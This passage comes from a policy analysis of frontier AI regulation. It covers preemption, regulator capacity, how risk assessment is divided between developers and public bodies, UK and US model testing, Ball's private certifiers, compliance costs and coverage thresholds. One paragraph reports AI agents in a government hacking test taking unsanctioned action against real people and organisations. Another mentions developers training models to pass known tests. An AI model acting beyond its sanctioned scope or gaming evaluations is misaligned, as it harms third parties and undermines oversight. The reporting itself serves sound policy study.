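People who otherwise agree on federal rules disagree on the last row. The letter that ARI signed asks Congress to let states go further than federal rules. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should replace state rules, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

Senators have considered similar powers. A September draft bill would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would move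 part of the burden of proof to the company. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

### Whether officials could do the work in time

An American regulator would probably face the same hiring problem as the EU's AI Office. A regulator that cannot judge a safety case may approve a bad one or reject a good one. Official approval could also make the public trust a model more than it should.

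ARI accepts that developers have the deepest expertise. It wants dedicated funding for examiners and suggests adopting a national laboratory's special hiring and pay rules. Microsoft adds that governments can build on testing methods that companies already use, while keeping authority over the requirements. This approach seems workable for a few companies, though the government would still depend on them for much of its information.

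ARI expects the number of examinations to be a bigger problem than the examiners' ability. If six developers each released four major models a year, and one team needed a month to examine each model, the team would need two years to examine one year's models. The government could hire more teams, use private verifiers, or examine only the models that differ most from earlier ones.

A queue like that would matter most under a licensing system, where a company could not release a model until the team had finished. The argument about losing the lead to China is also strongest there. The 2026 proposals would cause less delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company can release a model without waiting for its verifier, and examiners inside a company could do much of their work before the launch date. But the shorter delay also reduces protection, because a fault can be discovered after the public already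 has the model.

### Whether the rules would protect large firms

Strict rules can help established leading companies, since they can afford compliance staff and a newcomer may not be able to. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, replies that it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves startups alone, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

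That protects most startups, but not a company that is growing into a rival. Under ARI's plan, a safeguard that one rich developer has shown to work can become a requirement for every company the plan covers. The requirement might be easy to meet for a company with billions in revenue but very hard for one that has just passed $100 million in training costs.

Large developers also help to shape the rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. A company can sincerely support regulation and still prefer a version that suits it.

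### Political misuse

An official who can stop a model can also threaten to stop it. A president could use that power to punish a company whose chief executive had criticised him, or to help a friend's company catch up. An order to stop a model would be hard to challenge if he called it a safety measure, particularly if the evidence was secret.

The government may already have much of this power without a statute. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying the grounds. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it. A law that set out the grounds and procedure for blocking a release would limit officials as well as companies.

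The FRONTIER Act would do some of this. Its emergency orders would be the only legal way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to tell Congress about each order within three days and publish the final orders.

But the secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the secretary issued a final order. The company could ask for a hearing sooner, but the secretary would run it. Rivals release new models every few months, so a baseless 45-day order could still seriously harm the company.

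ARI's version is safer in this respect. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent. Officials could hardly assemble that evidence in three days unless their examiners already knew the model.

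## Which risks companies can assess and which need public bodies

An examiner inside a company can learn a great deal about its model and still misjudge the risk, because some of the relevant facts are held elsewhere. For example, no single developer's records contain a ransomware gang's plans, its victims' losses or the help it gets from other companies' models. Before requiring a developer to assess a risk, a government needs to know whether the developer has the necessary facts or could get them.

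### What developers know and what they lack

As supporters of self-policing rightly argue, developers know their own models best. They chose the training data and can test unreleased versions with the safeguards switched off.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists seven safety tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security weaknesses, making the model harder to trick and watching for illicit requests. Two others are giving the government models to test before release and sharing data on how people use them. So a company may have to help assess a risk that it could not assess alone.

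The information a developer lacks is mostly about the world around the model. Its logs may show an account asking how backup software works, but not that the police have been following the account's owner for a year. The developer can't see what the same person asks a competitor's model, and it knows little about what happens to an office after the staff start using its product.

Developers can fill some of these gaps by hiring people who have investigated criminal gangs or buying reports from security firms, but they cannot buy secret intelligence. Ball also warns that developers who share safety information with each other may break antitrust law, so he thinks a third party, public or private, has to pass that information between them.

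### Four risks and who can assess them

| Risk | What the developer knows | What it may lack | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability | Training data, test results, behaviour without safeguards | Secret knowledge about weapons, results for rivals' unreleased models | Government testers |
| A cyberattack using the model | Suspicious accounts and requests | Who the attackers are, what victims lost | Police, intelligence agencies, insurers, security firms |
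| Job losses | Which tasks people give the model | Whether employers cut jobs, and what happens to the workers | Statistical agencies, employers, economists |
| The combined effect of many models | What its own model contributes | What every other model contributes | A body with access to several companies |

A developer can do most of the assessment of its model's dangerous capabilities. For example, it can find out whether the model can break into a network by letting it try. But that gives the developer perhaps half of what it needs to assess the risk of cyberattacks, because a capability causes losses only when a criminal uses it against a poorly defended victim.

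Companies are much less able to assess job losses. A developer might see accountants giving its model more bookkeeping every month, but not whether their employers have stopped hiring juniors as a result, taken on more clients, or cut staff because of a recession. Working that out takes employment records from thousands of firms. If a law required each developer to estimate job losses, the estimates would probably be bad. Requiring developers to share usage data instead would help a statistical agency produce a better estimate.

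The combined effect of several companies' models is the hardest for a single company to assess. If six developers each keep the losses their model adds within $26 million a year, the limit in the earlier example, total added losses could still reach $156 million. They could also be much lower if criminals all choose the most helpful model. A criminal could also split the work, asking one model to map a network and another to write the program that locks the files, so that neither request looks alarming. None of the six companies could tell which of these was happening.

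### Dividing evaluation into layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, propose a division of labour along similar lines. They sort evaluations into three layers, each of which takes in more of the model's surroundings, and illustrate them with misinformation:

1. **Capability.** Testers check how often the model gets facts wrong. The developer has primary responsibility, because it knows the system and controls how it is built.
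2. **Human interaction.** Researchers study whether people believe the errors, which depends on who they are and how the product labels its answers. The company that builds the application is best placed to do this, since it can see how customers use it.
3. **Systemic impact.** Researchers look for effects on a whole society, such as falling trust in the news. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed here, because they know the field in question and can follow it for years.

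These responsibilities can overlap. Weidinger and colleagues see good reasons for outside auditors to test capabilities too. They also note that one company often builds both the model and the application, which makes it responsible for both of the first two layers.

All 13 researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which is a reason to check whether the scheme requires too little of developers. It leaves outsiders to assess the layer where harm is hardest to trace to a company. But Weidinger and colleagues also say that developers can often control problems that arise between the layers. For example, if a public study finds that a product misleads elderly users, the developer can change the product, even if it could not have done the study itself.

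Timing is a bigger weakness, because a study of systemic impact can take years and the model may be long out of use before it is finished. Weidinger and colleagues point out that later evaluation is more accurate but can change much less of what a company builds. They suggest doing some work on every layer from the start. For instance, economists could study the effects of a comparable older technology before a new model exists.

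Weidinger and colleagues want a legitimate process, rather than developers, to determine which results count as safe enough. That process could involve an expert group, a democratic institution or a deliberation that includes the people affected.

### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each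 risk.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility in three parts:

- obligation, meaning how far an actor should take the lead in addressing the risk
- capability, meaning how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, meaning how far it causes or contributes to the harm

The experts rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) for each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI got a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, got 4 or 5 for most of them. People who are affected by AI without necessarily using it got only 2 or 3, although the experts considered them highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk.

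The developers' high scores are ambiguous because the experts gave one rating for all three parts together. A 5 might mean that developers cause a risk, that they can fix it, or that they ought to try. A developer could get a high score for job losses because its product causes them, even if it cannot measure those losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the parts, and they did not ask which remedies would work.

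If developers and governments are both mainly responsible, as their high scores suggest, each can wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition makes developers less careful and tempts them to lobby for weaker regulation, so developers and governments may fail at the same time.

The panel was not a random sample. Some members put themselves forward, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people invited through trackable channels, 163 took part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

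These problems matter most for the panel's predictions. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated chances of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters. Earlier research has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

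The ratings of responsibility have a different limitation, because much of the disagreement about who should be responsible for a risk is about values. Better data could settle who is exposed to the risk, but it couldn't fully settle that disagreement. A legislature has good reason to listen when so many specialists name the same two groups, but it doesn't have to agree with them.

### Britain's public testers

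Governments need staff who can assess AI risks if they are to share this work with companies, and Britain has gone furthest in building that capacity. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body established in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. The UK government describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

AISI's newest results, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from hacking tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute designed in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on an easier network, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra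 models broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so the gang in the ransomware example could pay for almost 6,000 attempts with its $1 million. But AISI had disabled the model's safeguards for the test, and the gang would need a model without them too. The test network also had no staff defending it, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but much weaker evidence of how often criminals will succeed.

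OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra on its own. On 3 September it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level no earlier model had reached, and delayed public access, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private assessor Irregular, reports that the model's success rate on hard hacking challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the most difficult category. AISI concluded in December that its own results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

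In this case a company assessed a dangerous capability correctly and published an unwelcome result almost three months before the public body reported. This supports letting developers do this work. But OpenAI's finding was easier to trust than a finding of safety would have been, because the company had little to gain by exaggerating the danger. Independent tests are most useful when a developer says its model is safe, and one agreement about a dangerous model is weak evidence of how often the company and the public body would agree in those cases.

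A public body can also compare different companies' models. AISI found that two open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It worked with its American counterpart, CAISI, on a similar test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Such comparisons give a better baseline for marginal risk because they indicate how soon criminals could get the same help elsewhere. A developer can test its rivals' open models, but it can't ask a competitor to switch off the safeguards on a closed model.

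Public bodies that test models can cause harm too. During a routine test of hacking skills in 2026, AI agents that AISI was running took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated it and changed its security, though more work remains. Any rules on containing models during tests should therefore cover government laboratories as well as companies.

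Most of this work is in the capability layer, where developers are already strongest. AISI has done some research on wider effects, including a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity. But the British government says its controlled tests do not assess risk in the real world. Better hacking tests, for example, will not measure changes in employment.

### Testing in the United States

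American testing is harder to judge. In a June 2026 order, Trump created a voluntary 30-day window for companies to show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that officials finished a framework for the tests in August, weeks after AI agents broke into several companies' systems.

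In principle this arrangement suits cyberattacks well, because the agencies know things about attackers that no company does. They could test a new model on methods that a hostile group already uses, and tell the developer what to guard against.

It is unknown whether they do so. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. ARI's claim that the administration regularly blocks releases is hard to reconcile with an order that gives it no power to do so.

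Some secrecy about the tests is sensible, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding which agency does the testing, how long it takes or what happens after a bad result. Britain publishes its findings without disclosing all of its tests.

### What outside assessors need

An assessor first needs the right version of the model. If AISI had tested the Astra models with their safeguards on, it would have learned something about the safeguards but little about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Ideally, an assessor would test a model both with and without its safeguards.

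Assessors also need enough time and computing power. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. Assessors need internal records too, as the evaluation group METR found when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

Much of this access depends on companies' willingness to grant it. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as voluntary. A company that disliked a finding could be slower to help next time, and an assessor who knows this may soften the report. The auditors promised in the White House accord could face the same pressure. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, would remove most of that pressure.

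Developers run some tests so often that the scores become targets, and a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want safety to be checked with separate tests that developers can neither see nor reconstruct. They also want models to be evaluated by different people from those who build them. Keeping the tests secret is difficult in practice, because an assessor who uses a model on the company's computers reveals the questions to the company. The company would have to agree not to keep them, or let the assessor run the model elsewhere.

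Independent staff are also hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer and may own its shares. Ball suggests making assessors sell such shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off assessors' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Each of these rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. The limit on staff would probably do the most harm, because it excludes people with relevant knowledge, whereas the rule on shares removes only their financial interest.

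Public bodies may also have conflicts of interest. The UK government calls AI central to its "mission of national renewal", and its AI Security Institute has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Publishing results, including unwelcome ones, gives some protection against political and commercial influence.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball doubts that a government agency could keep up with the technology. He proposed instead that government license private certifiers and let developers choose among them. He now works at OpenAI, which would be one of the companies affected.

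Under his plan, a government commission licenses certifiers that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry. Each publishes its own safety standards. A developer may sign up with any certifier, which then audits it once a year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer for damages. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdraws its certificate.

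Ball defends the exchange by comparing AI to the telephone. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks almost any misuse of something as general as intelligence could count as foreseeable in court. He also expects competing certifiers to find cheaper and better ways to check companies, including some that use AI.

In the ransomware example, a small firm could not sue a certified developer that had merely been careless. The firm would lose little in practice, since it would struggle to prove such a case anyway. The victims of a major disaster would lose more, because they could afford good lawyers. To address this, Ball offers a variation that gives full protection only below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. The protection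 would never cover a company's own use of its models, so it would not have helped OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would address this by letting the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove protection from every developer it had certified, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives a careful company a strong reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the rule might also make the commission reluctant to act, because one decision could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

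Certifiers could assess some risks much better than others. They could check dangerous capabilities and safeguards against misuse, and could pass safety information between companies that may not share it directly. The plan covers physical injury and property damage, but not job losses. A certifier with only two clients would also miss the combined effect of many models, unless the commission collected results from all certifiers.

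### Preparing society for harmful uses

Even perfect assessors would not stop every dangerous model from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, point out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers will leave out safeguards, and users can cheaply remove them from models they have downloaded. Limits on models also block useful work, because the knowledge of virology that might help a terrorist also helps students and doctors.

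Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to reduce the harm that a given AI capability does once people have it. They describe three ways to do this, using the example of a criminal who sends a company's staff convincing fake emails to get at its secrets:

- *Avoidance* makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping staff contact details private.
- *Defence* makes it less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff to spot fake emails and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files.
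- *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones.

Isolated backups are a good remedy for ransomware victims. In Murray and colleagues' model, about 128 attacks a year succeed without AI, and recovery costs about $650,000 each time. If backups halved that cost, firms would save roughly $42 million a year, whichever AI model the criminals used and even if its developer ignored every safety rule.

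Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They have an interest in saying so, because they were announcing a new research organisation devoted partly to resilience, but others have reached similar conclusions. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

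Resilience makes small firms pay for backups that a developer's model made necessary, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it. A developer might also cite better defences as a reason to weaken its own safeguards. And defences spread slowly. Thousands of small firms may take years to improve their backups, while one developer can tighten a safeguard for all its users in a day. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on models, which seems right, particularly for disasters that would leave little to repair.

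The response to job losses has to be almost entirely adaptation, because a safeguard that stopped a model from doing paid work would remove most of the model's value. Bernardi and colleagues mention the possibility of paying displaced workers more than they used to earn, which only a government could organise on a large scale.

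## What the work costs and which companies should have to do it

A developer may have the facts it needs to assess a risk and still object to the cost of the work. How fair that objection is depends on the cost and on what the developer can afford. Anthropic's stock market filings show what one leading company can afford, but reliable cost figures are much harder to find.

### Estimates of the cost

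*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* gives the most specific estimate for a frontier AI law. It estimates that complying with the New York law takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, including 400 to 600 hours to write the safety protocols, and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost $420,000 to $560,000.

This analysis is weak evidence. It is an unsigned page on the website of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, with a notice that its content is "user-generated and unverified". It seems to describe the act as it stood before the 2026 amendments. The hours also add up to little more than one full-time employee, who could perhaps handle the paperwork but not a serious programme of testing.

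The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has tried a similar method. Its paper *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required by California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule. The chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than conventional estimates, which the paper calls "notoriously unreliable". But the chatbots had no records of how long companies really took, so their figures may be no better.

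AEI (2025) also used four chatbots to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. The estimates were $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. AEI was arguing against the bill, which covers ordinary business software, so the estimates are weak evidence of the costs for frontier developers.

There seems to be no sound public figure for the cost of the safety work itself. A thousand runs of AISI's hardest hacking test would cost $168,000 at the median of $168 a run, but people also had to design the test network and study the results. Five testers at an assumed $1,500 a day each would cost $150,000 over the 20 working days that the EU's Code suggests for most kinds of test, and a developer has to run many kinds.

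Outside audits have no established price either, because the first mandatory ones, in Illinois, are not due until 2028. California's legislators planned to wait until 2030 to require audits so that the auditing industry could grow. They dropped the requirement in response to opposition to SB 53, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Some developers may end up paying for more than a yearly visit from outside evaluators. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

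Spending on safety staff is hard to define. An engineer who makes a model harder to trick also makes it a better product, and security measures against theft protect trade secrets as well as the public. A company could count all of this as safety spending when it wants credit for being careful, or leave most of it out when it wants to show that a new law would be expensive.

### What a leading developer can afford

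Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in its amended filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), or about $68 billion a year if revenue stays level. Suppose the law required safety work that cost every developer $10 million a year, the same as the safeguards in the ransomware example.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Share that a $10 million bill would take |
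|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.015% |
| A company at California's cut-off for large developers | $500 million | 2% |
| A small developer | $20 million | 50% |

Anthropic takes in $10 million in under an hour and a half. The small developer would have to spend half its revenue on this work before paying for computing or any other staff.

Despite that revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. One quarter's share of the yearly bill would have increased the loss by less than half a percent. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion in cash, though it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

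Anthropic's shareholders have little ground to object to its spending on safety. The company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. This status permits generous spending on safety but doesn't guarantee it. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would pay for safety.

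Public testing bodies have much less money than developers. In 2023 the British government gave the taskforce that later became AISI an initial £100 million, which is less than Anthropic now takes in on an average day. The 100 staff that the Code's chairs wanted for the AI Office's safety unit would cost about $20 million a year, assuming $200,000 each. Developers could easily fund such bodies through fees, but a body that depends on a few companies for its income needs protection from their influence.

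Delay is probably the largest cost of safety rules for a leading developer. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, delaying it by four weeks would cost about $260 million in sales, or 26 times the yearly bill in the example. Customers might also move to a rival for good. So a developer may reasonably object to the cost of a rule that delays releases, but hardly to the cost of one that requires it to write reports and hire testers.

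### Which companies the laws cover

A compliance cost that is trivial for one company would ruin another, so legislators have tried to cover only the companies that matter most. The main laws use two tests: how much computing went into training a model, and how much money the company earns or spends.

| Law | Computing used in training | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No minimum, but simpler compliance for smaller firms |
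| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for most duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, before its amendment | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus some smaller models derived from larger ones | At least $100 million spent on training computing |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million a year for most duties |

California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year. Under the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible criteria for any coverage rule, though a rule could meet all of them and still miss the most dangerous models.

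If a law applies above a threshold of training compute, a developer usually knows early on whether it will be covered, because it plans its computing before training starts. Counting the operations can be difficult, though. SB 53 counts those used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes as well as in the initial training, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some harder cases. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it is unclear whether the repeated work should count. A model that keeps learning after release could pass the threshold just because people use it. A developer could also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor that falls below the threshold.

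A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations can become both too broad and too narrow. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford that many operations, including some that are well behind the leaders. Better methods also let the leaders achieve the same abilities with fewer operations, which could put capable models below the threshold. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53's limited scope but warns about this second problem, saying that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a tenth as many in about four and a half years.

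It may already be happening faster. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many had used considerably fewer, and an Anthropic employee confirmed that the figure includes training after the first stage, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

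If even one Claude model crossed the compute threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a framework. But according to the National Law Review, the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to new or substantially changed frontier models, so the act would not have required one for most of the year's Claude releases. SB 53 would not apply to a company that never crossed the threshold, even if it had $68 billion in revenue.

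Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore could not reliably tell which models were above the threshold, so it also does poorly on California's third criterion.

Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ would cover more of these models, though it is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many. It would also cover more small companies. Anthropic has proposed that figure in a draft federal bill, and the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Sacks has invested in technology start-ups and Anthropic competes with some of them, so both have an interest in where the threshold is set. Sacks is probably right that a fixed threshold would cover more companies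 each year, because computing is getting cheaper.

California added a revenue test "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and later raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to win over opponents. The test counts affiliates' revenue, so a rich parent company cannot avoid the requirements by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

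Revenue is easy to check, especially for a listed company, but it is a poor guide to danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion and train a frontier model before selling anything. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If a company with $480 million in annual revenue grew that fast, its revenue would be almost $6 billion the next year, and the law would still treat it as small during that year.

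**Research spending.** Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a test based on yearly spending on AI research or computing. This would cover the rich start-up, and Anthropic too, however few operations its latest model needed. It would also let the law deal with risks that no single model creates, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or a thief stealing research secrets. The New York legislature's original RAISE Act had a similar test, set at $100 million, but it counted only spending on computing and applied alongside the compute threshold (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

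A spending test works less well for companies that cheaply copy the abilities of leading models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which can transfer much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered some distilled models, but only if their developer also met the spending test.

In principle, the best test of which companies should have to do this work is the measured capability of their models. If a model can break into a well-defended network, the amount of compute used to train it should matter little. The AI Act already allows some of this, because the European Commission can decide that a model below the compute threshold has systemic risk.

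The practical difficulty is that somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing. Dangerous abilities are also likely to appear during training, before there is a finished model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that a legal definition could not yet specify which properties are dangerous because researchers still disagreed too much about them. Since then, the evidence on hacking has become much clearer, but the evidence on deception is still harder to interpret.

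A cheaper measure might help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they help a criminal.

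The most workable rule at present is probably to cover any company that trains general-purpose models and meets at least one of several criteria, such as a high research budget, high revenue or a dangerous result in a standard evaluation. SB 53 instead applies its heavier duties only to companies that meet both of its criteria, so a company avoids those duties if either criterion fails to catch it.

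Someone has to keep the thresholds current. Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on California's policy report, defends thresholds because they keep rules proportionate, but warns that fixed numbers are especially likely to become obsolete. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general change which companies were covered, but the final act leaves this to the legislature. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* says the state's first official recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, which is less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure.

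### Open-weight models that trail the frontier

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models on their own computers. If such a model trails a closed one by a few months, as the two open-weight models in AISI's hacking comparison did, its developer can truthfully say that the model has no new capabilities.

An open model can add risk even when a closed model has had the same ability for months. The closed model had safeguards, and its developer could watch for suspicious accounts. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. So the open model may give a ransomware gang its first dependable access to that ability.

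The delay has some value. Software companies can fix the flaws found using the closed model, and the open-weight developer can learn from how people misused that model. The developer can also reuse published tests, which should make its own assessment cheaper.

Developers can't carry out several common safety duties for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded the weights and can run their own copies, the developer can't monitor how they use the model or withdraw it. The developer saves the cost of that work, but the assessment before release matters more because it is the last chance to prevent harm. Testers should remove the model's safeguards before assessing it, because criminals will remove them too. The AI Act takes roughly this approach, exempting free and open-source models from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

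Open-weight developers range from university groups to some of the world's richest companies, so you can't infer what a developer can afford from the fact that it releases its weights. Many of the best open models come from China. American or European law can restrict their sale in those markets, but it can hardly stop a criminal from downloading one. Strict duties on domestic open-weight developers would therefore prevent less harm if equally capable foreign models remained available.

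### When a company is too small to assess a severe risk

Suppose a start-up with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue has trained a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. It employs no biologists and cannot afford the $10 million that the safety work would cost.

Under SB 53, California currently excuses the start-up from most of this work. If its model exceeds the compute threshold, the start-up has to report critical incidents and, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, publish a high-level transparency report. It doesn't need a framework for catastrophic risk. If the model is below the threshold, the start-up has no obligations under the law.

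Most start-ups' models are far less capable than the leaders', so excusing them usually adds little risk to the public. It also makes it easier for new competitors to enter the market. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a regulator with few experts should not spend their time on companies that pose little danger. But these reasons apply only to companies whose models are harmless. If this start-up's model helps someone make a virus, the company's small size will not reduce the harm to the victims.

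The start-up may also have more money to spend than it earns in revenue. If investors gave it $100 million to train the model, $10 million of safety work would add 10% to the cost, and the start-up could have budgeted for it from the start. This argument gets weaker as training gets cheaper. For a model that cost $5 million to train, the same safety work would triple the total.

A government could instead test the start-up's model free of charge, using biologists who know things about weapons that the company could not legally learn. It could also publish standard tests or let small developers share an assessor. The EU's Code already allows smaller firms to ask the AI Office for help. Taxpayers would cover part of a private company's expenses, but a few hundred thousand dollars of testing is far less than an epidemic would cost.

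Public testers can tell the start-up that its model is dangerous, but the start-up would still need people to watch for misuse and protect the weights from theft every day. It could perhaps let a larger company host the model and do that work for a share of the revenue.
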